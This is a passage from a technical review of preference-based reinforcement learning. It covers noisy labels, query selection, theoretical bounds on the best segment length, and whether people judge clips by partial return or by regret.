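The last column comes from a separate set of runs, apparently with the same budgets. Mistakes cut the Quadruped score by more than half but hardly affected Button Press. The Hammer scores vary too much between runs to rank the teachers. Even with the perfect teacher, the Quadruped score was 620, well below the 925 that Hu and colleagues report for SAC with the true reward. PEBBLE's success in matching SAC in the original experiments may therefore depend on details of the training set-up.

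A 10% error rate can do this much damage because a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction adds a lot to the loss. If the reward model gives every correct answer a probability of 0.95, the 10% of labels that are wrong account for 87% of the total loss, so training pushes the reward strongly toward fitting them.

The undecided teacher's success is more surprising because it gives fewer definite answers than the perfect one. B-Pref reports the same pattern on Quadruped. A likely reason is that a forced choice between two nearly equal segments is correct but misleading, because the loss falls as the model's predicted difference grows, even when the true difference is tiny. A tie shows that the partial returns are close, and a perfect teacher's answer carries no such information about the size of the difference.

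### Which pairs to ask about, and when

B-Pref compares random choice (uniform sampling) and ensemble disagreement with several other ways of choosing queries. Entropy sampling keeps the pairs for which a single model's predicted preference probability is closest to 0.5. Coverage sampling picks pairs whose states differ as much as possible from those in the other chosen pairs, without using the reward model. Two hybrids filter pairs by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage sampling.

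On Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling gave the best results, even though they also drew more ties from the undecided teacher. Pairs on which the reward models disagree tend to be close, and such pairs often end in ties. Coverage sampling was no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

A tie can still be useful. Suppose one model gives the first segment a 0.9 probability of winning and another gives it 0.1. A tie sets the target at 0.5, so both models are wrong by 0.4. If all the models give the first segment 0.95 and the teacher picks it, each is wrong by only 0.05. Ties are therefore useful in disagreement sampling, but less useful in entropy sampling, where they confirm predictions that are already near 0.5. Entropy sampling must gain mainly from the pairs that the teacher does decide.

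These gains depend on the task. In PEBBLE's tests, Lee and colleagues found no benefit on Walker and Cheetah and little difference on closing a drawer or opening a window. The uncertainty-based methods were generally better on the harder robot-arm tasks. Careful selection makes each label more useful, which matters only when labels are scarce. The Walker and Cheetah tests used 1,400 queries, enough for PEBBLE to match training on the true reward, so there was little room for better queries to improve the results. Having enough labels does not explain why disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks in the 2017 experiments.

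Lee and colleagues also varied the schedule while keeping the total number of queries fixed. A uniform schedule has the same number of queries in every session. A decaying schedule starts with sessions twice that size and shrinks them roughly in proportion to $T/(t+T)$ at time step $t$. An increasing schedule starts with sessions half the uniform size and enlarges them. In most environments, neither did much better than the uniform schedule. This is compatible with the poor results in 2017 when every label was collected at the start, because all three schedules continue to collect labels as the agent improves. PEBBLE's exploration phase also makes early queries more varied than clips of an untrained agent would be.

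### Queries about behaviour the agent has left behind

An answer to a query can improve the reward model without helping the agent. PEBBLE draws its queries from stored behaviour, some of which comes from much earlier policies. Hu and colleagues argue that many queries therefore concern situations the current agent rarely encounters, a problem they call query-policy misalignment.

The researchers first demonstrated it on a flat square, where the agent had to reach the far corner. The teacher answered only eight queries about five-step segments. Random choice and disagreement sampling both tended to pick segments from places that the current policy did not visit. On Walker and Cheetah, the researchers calculated that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the segments PEBBLE chose for its queries.

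Their remedy is to ask only about recent behaviour. On most tasks, they cut the query buffer from the 100 trajectories listed in their PEBBLE settings to 10, and picked pairs from it at random. This change alone considerably improved PEBBLE on two Walker tasks and on Cheetah. Their full method, QPA, also takes half of the agent's training steps from the same recent trajectories, and makes 20 pairs of slightly shorter segments from each labelled pair, keeping the same label.

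QPA scored 672, 803 and 862 on Walker with 60, 100 and 150 queries, so it did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE did with 150, although the other two changes were partly responsible. Selection made no difference on Walker at 1,400 queries, which is consistent with the idea that selection matters when labels are scarce. On the walking task for Quadruped, QPA scored 670 against 491 for PEBBLE with disagreement sampling. This is much weaker evidence, because both scores had a standard deviation of about 300 over five runs.

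Hu and colleagues support the idea with a simple bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the steps that the current policy takes, and the learning algorithm adds an error of at most $\alpha$ when it estimates long-run value. Then the average error in the estimated value of the agent's behaviour is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is now the agent's discount on later rewards. With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in long-run value. Errors in places that the policy never visits do not enter the bound. However, the bound only concerns how well the agent can value its present behaviour. To improve, the agent must also judge actions it does not yet take, and a reward model fitted only to recent behaviour may be wrong about those.

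In practice, narrow queries still did better. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer. When they used 50 recent trajectories instead of 10, QPA lost its advantage on the Quadruped running task. Using five trajectories was not always better than using 10, perhaps because segments from so few trajectories are too similar to compare usefully.

This cannot explain the failures of disagreement sampling in 2017, because the agents used then were on-policy and, as Hu and colleagues note, on-policy systems query current behaviour anyway. One possible explanation is poor uncertainty estimates from a small ensemble.

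Hu and colleagues also collected 100 labels on Cheetah from two people, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The agent trained on human labels moved more naturally than one trained on scripted labels, which sometimes rolled over. The scripted labels depend only on forward speed, so a robot lying down and sliding forward ranked above one standing still.

### Filtering out wrong answers

The simplest defence against wrong labels is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Lee and colleagues replaced each definite answer (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) and found only marginal gains on Walker with the mistaken teacher. Cheng and colleagues raised the error rate to 30%, and smoothing again made little difference, changing the Walker score from 431 to 425 and the Quadruped score from 125 to 117.

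Lee and colleagues present label smoothing as the safeguard from 2017, but the two differ. The 2017 safeguard allows for random answers, which limits how confident a prediction can be, so no label can add more than 3 to the loss. Label smoothing sets no such limit, so a confident prediction that contradicts a wrong label can still add a very large amount. The weak results for smoothing therefore do not show that the 2017 safeguard was useless.

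RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues, tries to identify the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is more likely to be wrong. At each update, RIME calculates $-\ln p$ for every label, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gave the teacher's answer. It discards labels for which this value exceeds a threshold that adapts during training. If the value exceeds $3 \ln 10$, which means $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, RIME instead reverses the label and uses it.

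A filter like this depends on a sensible reward model from the start. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward. This also reduces the drop in performance that occurs when PEBBLE switches to a newly fitted reward.

The table compares the two methods at a fixed query budget as the share of wrong labels rises. The units are the same as before.

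| Task (queries) | PEBBLE, 10% | PEBBLE, 20% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 10% | RIME, 20% | RIME, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500) | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped (2,000) | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press (10,000) | 93 | 22 | 18 | 99.9 | 92 | 39 |
| Hammer (20,000) | 37 | 20 | 16 | 47 | 41 | 2 |

RIME helps a great deal at a 20% error rate but not reliably at 30%, where it does no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer. PEBBLE's performance on Button Press seems robust at 10% but collapses at 20%.

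If a random 10% of answers are wrong, an answer can carry at most 0.53 bits of information, down from 1 bit with no errors. This maximum falls to 0.28 bits at 20% errors, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. Going from 10% to 20% errors therefore roughly halves the information per answer, so twice as many labels should make up for it.

With RIME, doubling the number of labels nearly made up for an increase in the error rate from 10% to 20%. The scores were 894 on Walker, 477 on Quadruped and 93 on Button Press, close to those at 10%, although the runs vary enough that the closeness is partly luck. With twice the labels, PEBBLE recovered most of its Walker score, reaching 656, but scored only 26 on Button Press. Without a filter, the reward model evidently learns from the wrong labels, so they do more than dilute the information.

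The same arithmetic suggests that collecting more labels soon becomes impractical. At a 40% error rate, ten times as many labels raised RIME's Walker score only from 498 to 555.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people. Five students with no background in robotics each labelled 100 pairs per method to teach a hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE.

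This would be hard to explain if the students' errors were random. At a 40% error rate, 100 such labels would carry about 3 bits, which is hardly enough to specify a backflip. More probably, the students erred mostly on pairs where the answer mattered little, or they used reasonable criteria that differed from the experts' formula. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful a set of human labels is.

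In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on what the clips show. In one version, the teacher errs more often when the two clips are similar. In another, errors depend on how much the clips differ in the torques the robot applies, because violent movements can make behaviour hard to judge. A third flips the labels of the pairs whose predicted partial returns are closest. They set the overall error rate between 10% and 40%, as in tests of random flips.

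RIME did significantly worse with some of these patterns than with random errors, and in most settings methods without any filter outperformed it. On Walker, however, RIME did better with the torque-related errors than with random ones, and its advantage grew with the error rate.

The filter's design may explain why it misses errors on close pairs. By the end of training in the original RIME experiments, the threshold settled at about 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, so a label passed if the reward model gave it a probability above 0.38 or 0.49 respectively. When the model rates a pair as evenly matched, either label has a probability of 0.5, so a wrong label passes on both tasks. Errors tied to a visible feature can also pass, because the reward model can learn the pattern and then give those labels a higher probability.

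The third version flips every label among the closest pairs, which produces more errors than ordinary confusion would, since a person who cannot tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. The results are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in the filter than of how it would perform with people. Li and colleagues also used language models as teachers and found that the models' errors resembled the patterned errors.

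In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined how consistently people rate an agent, using recordings of 50 evaluators from an earlier study. Each evaluator watched an agent learn three visual games and rated it continuously between −1 and 1, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten in each of the others. Ji and Chen looked for similar moments at least 100 steps apart. In the examples they show, nearly identical behaviour received very different ratings. They suggest that people at first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed.

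The paper plots this inconsistency but does not calculate an error rate. Some of the inconsistency may also come from slow reactions, or from details that the researchers' measure of visual similarity missed. The evaluators also gave scores rather than comparing clips. A person who compares two clips applies the same standard to both at that moment, so becoming stricter during training does not affect the comparison. But if the person starts to care about different things, answers from early and late in training can contradict each other.

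Ji and Chen used this difference to correct the data, turning every run of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, into 45 comparisons. They counted a comparison as a tie if the two ratings differed by less than 5% of the scale. For the 15 evaluators with the best scores on cognitive tests, reward models fitted to these comparisons trained better agents than models fitted to the raw ratings. Removing either the five-second window or the ties made the results worse. But with all 50 evaluators, the comparisons did slightly worse than the raw ratings in a treasure-hunting game.

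To address the remaining problem, differences between evaluators, Ji and Chen fitted a separate reward model for each one, had all 50 models vote on each comparison, and used the share of votes as the label. Agents trained this way did about equally well whether the group included all the evaluators or only the top 15. In the bowling game, the simpler method of pooling everyone's data in a single reward model worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the two more complex games.

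## Mathematical results on the best segment length

A proof can cover every segment length, provided the teacher behaves as the proof assumes, whereas an experiment can test only a few lengths on a few tasks. Two recent sets of proofs seem to conflict. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) shows that cutting an episode into more and shorter segments can greatly speed up learning. Assmus and colleagues show that segments can also be too short, and that the best length grows with the amount of behaviour the teacher watches.

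### Rating segments one at a time

Du and colleagues divide every episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. The teacher watches the whole episode and gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down, without comparing it with anything. If the segment's partial return is $R$, the probability of a thumbs up is

$$\mu(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses this same S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, but applies it to the difference between two partial returns. Here it applies to just one, so a segment with a partial return of 0 has an even chance of a thumbs up.

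Before each episode, an algorithm called SegBiTS estimates the reward for every state-action pair from all the ratings so far. It adds random noise to these estimates to keep the agent exploring, then follows the policy that would be best if the noisy rewards were true. Du and colleagues measure its cumulative regret, which is how much less total reward the agent has earned after $K$ episodes than it would have by following the best policy from the start.

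Their upper bound on this regret contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can have. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of this kind. On the hardest tasks and in long enough runs, the regret of any algorithm is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{mK\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}\; e^{(1/2-c_0)\,Hr_{\max}/m}$$

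where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $c_0$ can be any small positive number. The two bounds nearly agree on the exponential factor but not on the rest. The upper bound grows with the cube of the number of states, for instance, and the lower bound only with its square root.

With $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, about 148, if the teacher rates the whole episode at once. With five segments it is $e^1$, about 2.7.

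This happens because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. In the hard case used in the proof, the right first action leads to a state that gives a reward of $r_{\max}$ on every later step, and any other action leads to a state that gives slightly less. Suppose the two states give 0.1 and 0.09 per step. The rewards over a whole episode then total about 10 and 9, and the teacher gives almost all episodes a thumbs up. Over segments of 20 steps, the totals are 2 and 1.8, and both kinds of segment get enough thumbs down for the agent to detect a difference.

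The table shows this calculation for several values of $m$. As a rough measure of difficulty, the last two columns give the number of ratings and the number of episodes needed for the gap between the two thumbs-down rates to equal the standard error of a measured rate. A reliable conclusion would take several times as many.

| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ | Thumbs down at 0.1 per step | Thumbs down at 0.09 per step | Ratings | Episodes |
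|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 148 | 0.0045% | 0.0123% | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 0.67% | 1.10% | 480 | 240 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.7 | 11.9% | 14.2% | 220 | 44 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 26.9% | 28.9% | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.05 | 47.5% | 47.8% | 40,000 | 400 |

Going from one segment to five makes the task about 300 times easier, but going from ten to a hundred makes it harder again. A single step has so little reward that its rating is close to a coin toss under either policy, and a hundred such ratings are less informative than ten ratings of longer segments, which are slightly less random. The factor $\sqrt m$ in the lower bound reflects this. If $c_0$ is negligible, the product of $\sqrt m$ and the exponential is smallest when $m = Hr_{\max}$, which is 10 in this example. The total reward of each segment is then at most 1. Du and colleagues stress the exponential gain from more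 segments. This gain holds while the sigmoid is flat, but their bound does not support using more segments after that.

They also ran SegBiTS on a small task with nine states, five actions and 100-step episodes, for 30,000 episodes and 20 runs at each of nine values of $m$ from 1 to 100. Regret fell rapidly as $m$ rose. With $r_{\max}$ at 0.5, the theoretical factor is 3.5 for $m = 20$ and about 72 billion for $m = 1$. Actual regret can't rise nearly that much, because even the worst agent loses at most 100 per episode. At $m = 1$, the lower bound only applies to runs of more than $10^{21}$ episodes. The agents with very long segments had presumably learned almost nothing when the runs ended, so the test confirms that ratings of such segments can be useless but doesn't verify the exponential rate.

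### Reporting a total instead

Segment length hardly matters if the teacher reports each segment's total reward, with random error, instead of a thumbs up or down. For this case, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that grows with $\sqrt{HK}$ and contains $m$ only inside a logarithm. Their lower bound, of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HK}$, doesn't contain $m$.

Short reports are more precise but cover less. In this model every step adds its own independent error, so the variance of a report's error is proportional to the segment's length. If each step contributes a variance of 1, one report on 100 steps has a variance of 100, and five reports on 20 steps each have a variance of 20. The sum of those five reports also has a variance of 100. A policy's value depends only on the expected total for an episode, so the shorter reports add little. The agent can still work out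 what individual steps are worth from episode totals because episodes contain different mixtures of steps, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from several bills.

In a test with three states and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

This result depends on how the teacher's error grows with length. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each $H$ steps long and with one label. The label must be right on average and lie between 0 and $H$, but is otherwise unrestricted. To reach a given accuracy, the agent needs about $H$ times as many trajectories as it would if it saw the reward of every step, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Length matters more here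 partly because the noise can be larger. For 100 steps, the standard deviation of a label's error can be as high as 50, compared with at most 10 in the model of Du and colleagues.

Learning gets much harder if the outcome isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks where a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and show that an agent may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, which is about a million for 20 steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that even when an agent collects its own data, some tasks whose rewards are easy to learn from per-step feedback become very hard if it sees only the outcome of the whole trajectory.

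### Larger problems and uneven segments

SegBiTS learns a separate reward for every state and action, which is impossible when there are millions of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so the agent only has to learn $d$ weights. The results follow the same pattern. With thumbs up or down, regret is at least of the order of $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\,d\sqrt{Km}$. This bound doesn't have the slack from $c_0$, but its proof requires $r_{\max}$ to be at least 0.5. With reported totals, the upper and lower bounds are both of the order of $d\sqrt{HK}$, up to logarithmic factors, and neither depends significantly on $m$.

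Experiments on the thumbs-up case used a task with 30 states, six actions and 24-step episodes. They covered eight values of $m$ from 1 to 24, with 20 runs of 20,000 episodes each. Regret fell substantially as $m$ rose, but it changed only mildly when the feedback was reported totals.

A flat sigmoid can't fully explain that fall. Rewards in this test were at most 0.1 per step, so a whole episode was worth at most 2.4, where the sigmoid still has some slope. The exponential factor is only 3.3 at $m = 1$ and falls to 1.05 at $m = 24$, while the factor $\sqrt m$ grows. Another likely cause is the algorithm's exploration noise. Both papers set its size with the same formula, which contains a term that grows with the square of the segment length. Agents with long segments therefore explore more, and some of their extra regret may come from this exploration rather than from uninformative ratings.

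Liu and colleagues also ask whether the segments should be equal. In this version the algorithm looks at the finished episode, decides where to cut it, and only then receives the ratings. A segment of length $\ell$ adds

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

to a sum inside the regret bound, so one long segment can outweigh all the others. Take 100 steps, five segments and $r_{\max} = 0.1$. Five segments of 20 steps give a sum of 48. One segment of 60 steps and four of 10 give 426. The bound depends on the square root of this sum, so the uneven cut roughly triples it, even before counting other terms that also grow with uneven lengths.

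In Liu and colleagues' experiments with four or six segments per episode, regret was also lowest when the segments were equal. It generally rose as they became more uneven, especially when one was very long. But the proof only shows that equal segments give the smallest bound, and the paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could gain from uneven ones. The model also leaves out a practical reason for uneven cuts. A person may find it easier to judge one complete manoeuvre, such as parking a car, than a clip that stops halfway through.

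### From ratings to comparisons

Most preference-based systems ask the teacher to compare two segments, which cancels whatever the two have in common. In the earlier example, whole episodes worth 10 and 9 both get a thumbs up almost every time, but a Bradley-Terry teacher who compares them picks the better one 73% of the time, which is informative. A comparison becomes uninformative when the two segments' returns are far apart, regardless of how large or small those returns are.

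Chen, Chen and colleagues analyse this problem for language models, where people compare whole responses, in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025). Under earlier guarantees, the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. If the system always compares a new response with a much worse one, the new response wins nearly every time, even if it could still be improved. Their algorithm instead draws the second response from a recent version of the model, and it replaces that version periodically during training. They prove that the number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with the reward range.

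The proof uses the same sigmoid, though it isn't about segments. Long segments can still produce informative answers if the system pairs segments of similar quality. Random pairing doesn't ensure this, because the difference in total reward between a consistently good segment and a consistently poor one grows in proportion to their length. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 more per step than another. A Bradley-Terry teacher prefers its segments 73% of the time when they are 10 steps long, 99.3% at 50 steps and 99.995% at 100. Choosing pairs of similar quality can therefore partly substitute for shortening segments. Ren and Xie likewise find that comparisons of whole trajectories can be nearly as good as numerical labels, apart from constants that depend on the preference model and could be large when the sigmoid is flat.

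### A teacher who looks ahead

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, has no reward model and instead makes the actions in preferred segments more likely. The teacher in their analysis gives each segment a score that includes a forecast:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma^1)-S(\sigma^2))}}$$

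$L$ is the segment length and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The sum covers the rewards before the segment's last step. $\hat Q$ is the teacher's estimate of the total reward the agent will earn from the last step onwards if it keeps its current policy, which can be wrong by up to $\nu$ in either direction.

Suppose two clips show a robot at the same average distance from its goal, approaching it in one and moving away in the other. A teacher who judges by partial return may see no difference, while one who looks ahead prefers the approaching robot. Looking ahead requires the teacher to know less than the regret model proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), under which the teacher has to know how well the best possible policy would do.

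Scoring the last step of a short segment by a forecast of its long-run value lets the segment stand in for a whole trajectory. Assmus and colleagues prove that, if the forecast equals the true value, improving the policy on segments moves it in the same direction as improving it on full trajectories.

They then ask how long the segments should be if the teacher watches $N$ steps, or $N/2L$ comparisons, at each policy update. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

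$$\frac{\sqrt{L\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term is sampling error. With rewards between 0 and 1, the true value of any segment's score lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scores. Doubling the segment length halves the number of scores, which makes this term about 1.4 times as large.

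The other term is the teacher's forecasting error. This error may be biased in the same direction every time, so collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it. Longer segments reduce it because the forecast starts further in the future, where errors are discounted more. With single-step segments, the full error $\nu$ remains.

For example, if $\gamma = 0.95$, $\nu = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, long-run values lie between 0 and 20, so the teacher's forecast can be off by half that range.

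| Segment length | Sampling error, N = 10,000 | Forecasting error | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10.00 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 3.77 | 5.49 | 4.32 |
| 60 | 2.98 | 0.48 | 3.46 | 1.43 |
| 86 | 3.56 | 0.13 | 3.69 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 5.43 | 1.72 |

The bound is smallest at about 60 steps for the smaller budget and about 86 for the larger one, so ten times as much viewing adds only about 26 steps to the best length. With the larger budget, segments that are too long raise the bound much less than segments that are too short. It rises by 37% with 200-step segments but more than triples with 20-step segments.

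The best segment length depends heavily on $\nu$, which Assmus and colleagues do not estimate for people. If $\nu$ were 1 instead of 10, the best length with 10,000 steps would be a single step, because a teacher who can forecast well from one moment gains little from seeing a longer segment.

### The robot experiments

Assmus and colleagues found that the best segment length for the running robot, HalfCheetah, rose as the viewing budget grew, which fits the bound. The standard budget was 90,000 steps per policy update, equivalent to 45 comparisons of whole 1,000-step trajectories, and the six budgets tested ranged from a sixteenth of that to twice as much. With 20-step segments, the standard budget allows 2,250 pairs per update, and the simulated teacher answered each pair 50 times so that the algorithm could estimate how strong the preference was. Over 100 updates, that comes to more than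 11 million answers, which is more feedback than any person could supply.

The experiment supports the predicted direction better than the explanation for it. The simulated teacher's forecast was the reward the robot actually earned in the rest of the recorded episode, counted over the same number of steps for both segments. Most of the error in such a forecast is random and averages out over many segments, but the bound concerns errors that don't average out. The steps also weren't independent. Each update used ten trajectories, or 10,000 distinct steps, so with the standard budget each step appeared in about nine pairs.

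The bound also leaves out a drawback of long segments that is specific to SP3O. To reuse a comparison after the policy has changed, the algorithm multiplies together one correction for every action in the segment. Longer segments therefore give noisier results, although the algorithm limits the size of each correction. This noise could make the best segment length shorter even if the teacher's forecasts were perfect.

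Assmus and colleagues also compared SP3O, with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three methods that learn from whole trajectories without a reward model. They used three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting, and later ran a smaller test on text. As episodes became longer, SP3O's reward per step improved on the walking robot Ant and on a swimming robot, and stayed level on HalfCheetah. Most of the other methods got worse or stayed level, though one also improved on Ant. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat every other method on each robot with at least one of its three segment lengths. This result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because testing three lengths gave SP3O three chances to win each comparison.

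The researchers divided the difference in return by the episode length before simulating the teacher's answer, so a given difference in average reward produced the same preference probability in short and long episodes. This removes the flat-sigmoid effect that drives the results of Du and colleagues, so that effect does not explain why the whole-trajectory methods did worse in longer episodes.

### Why the results differ

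The results differ because the two teachers know different things, so a short segment conveys different information in each setting. The amount of viewing does not explain the disagreement. Du and colleagues fix the number of episodes, and the teacher watches all of each one, while Assmus and colleagues fix the number of steps. In both cases, shorter segments mean more answers for the same viewing.

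Du and colleagues assume that a teacher's rating of a 20-step segment depends only on those 20 steps. The teacher doesn't have to consider what happens next, so short segments introduce no systematic error. Long segments work less well because their ratings become nearly unanimous.

In Assmus and colleagues' setup, the teacher scores the agent's whole future, however short the clip. Halving the segments gives twice as many estimates of the same quantity, but each relies more on the forecast. The bound assumes the algorithm can observe these scores directly, as when the teacher reports totals, so unanimous answers don't affect it. In practice, however, SP3O has to infer the gap between two scores from 50 yes-or-no answers. If the true preference is 99.9%, all 50 will usually agree, and because the sigmoid is so flat there, the algorithm can't distinguish this pair from one with a far larger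 gap.

Most experiments in this field fix the number of queries rather than the total amount of footage viewed, which shifts both results in favour of longer segments. With $n$ comparisons, the sampling error in the bound for SP3O becomes $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}/(1-\gamma)$, which does not depend on segment length. Longer segments still reduce the forecasting error, so the bound always improves with length. In the thumbs-up example, telling the two policies apart takes about 220 ratings of 20-step segments but 40,000 ratings of single steps. Segments can still be too long in this example, since whole episodes take 14,000 ratings. Both calculations fit the finding of Christiano and colleagues that single frames needed many more comparisons than clips did.

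Neither proof covers the usual system, which fits a reward model to comparisons of pairs and assumes that the teacher judges by partial return. Du and colleagues fit rewards to ratings of single segments, and SP3O uses pairs without a reward model. If the partial-return assumption is right, the teacher makes no forecast that could be wrong, and the main danger of long segments is that the gaps between them become too large. If people look ahead, a reward model will credit the visible steps with value that the teacher expects later. This error is worst for short segments. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the forecast has a weight in the score of 0.38 for a 20-step segment and 0.05 for a 60-step one.

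## Partial return or regret: what people judge when they compare segments

Most reward models and simulated teachers are based on the assumption that people judge segments by partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret instead. If so, human answers carry different information from those of simulated teachers, and segment length may matter differently.

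### Scoring outcomes and scoring decisions

Under the partial-return model, the probability that a person prefers the first segment is

$$P_{\text{return}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2))}}$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the segment's partial return. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in a shorter form. The regret model keeps the same curve but scores segments differently:

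$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total for taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Each term of the sum is therefore the reward that one action throws away, and it is zero if the action was the best available. When actions have certain results, the terms in the middle cancel and leave

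$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that loses 1 point on every step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip the agent makes only optimal moves, and in another it makes only poor ones. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. If both clips start five steps from the goal, where $V^*$ is −5, the good clip ends three steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The poor clip ends seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the good clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

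In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car's clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is the only event penalised in either clip.

When luck affects the result, the full regret formula scores only the decision, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. The formula also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

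Regret-based answers would also be more informative. The paper proves that an unlimited number of them always determines which policies are optimal, at any segment length and with or without random errors. Partial-return answers don't always do this. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with an equal chance of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A teacher who judges by partial return and makes no errors ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the answers can't be used to tell which choice is right. A teacher who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9.

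In simulations with gambles that won 1,000 or lost 50, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on all ten test grids and the partial-return model on none. Each model learned from answers it had generated itself, so these results show how useful people's answers would be if they followed each rule, but are not evidence about which rule people follow.

### What fifty people preferred

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them to judge a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. The instructions presented the points as dollars gained and lost.

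Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That is a lot of exclusions, but the second filter should not favour either model, since both rank a collision last. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 answers.

The researchers gave each model the true reward and measured how well it predicted those answers. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving a person's actual answer a probability of 54% under partial return and 56% under regret. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because the two models disagreed about them, so the models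 may differ less on ordinary pairs. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model's loss.

A more flexible model estimates how much weight people gave to each of three things: the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Under partial return, the weights would be 0, 1 and 0. Under regret, they would be −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore gave the van's final state almost as much weight as the regret model predicts, but gave its starting state only about half as much as predicted, so a van that started in a good position got some undeserved credit.

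The researchers next fitted reward functions to the answers and calculated the best policy for each. They scored policies on a scale where 0 matches random moves and 1 is optimal, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With about 180 or more answers, both models always gave near-optimal policies, and the regret model's were nearly always slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model gave near-optimal policies more often, but the difference was not significant for the smallest sets (p = 0.076).

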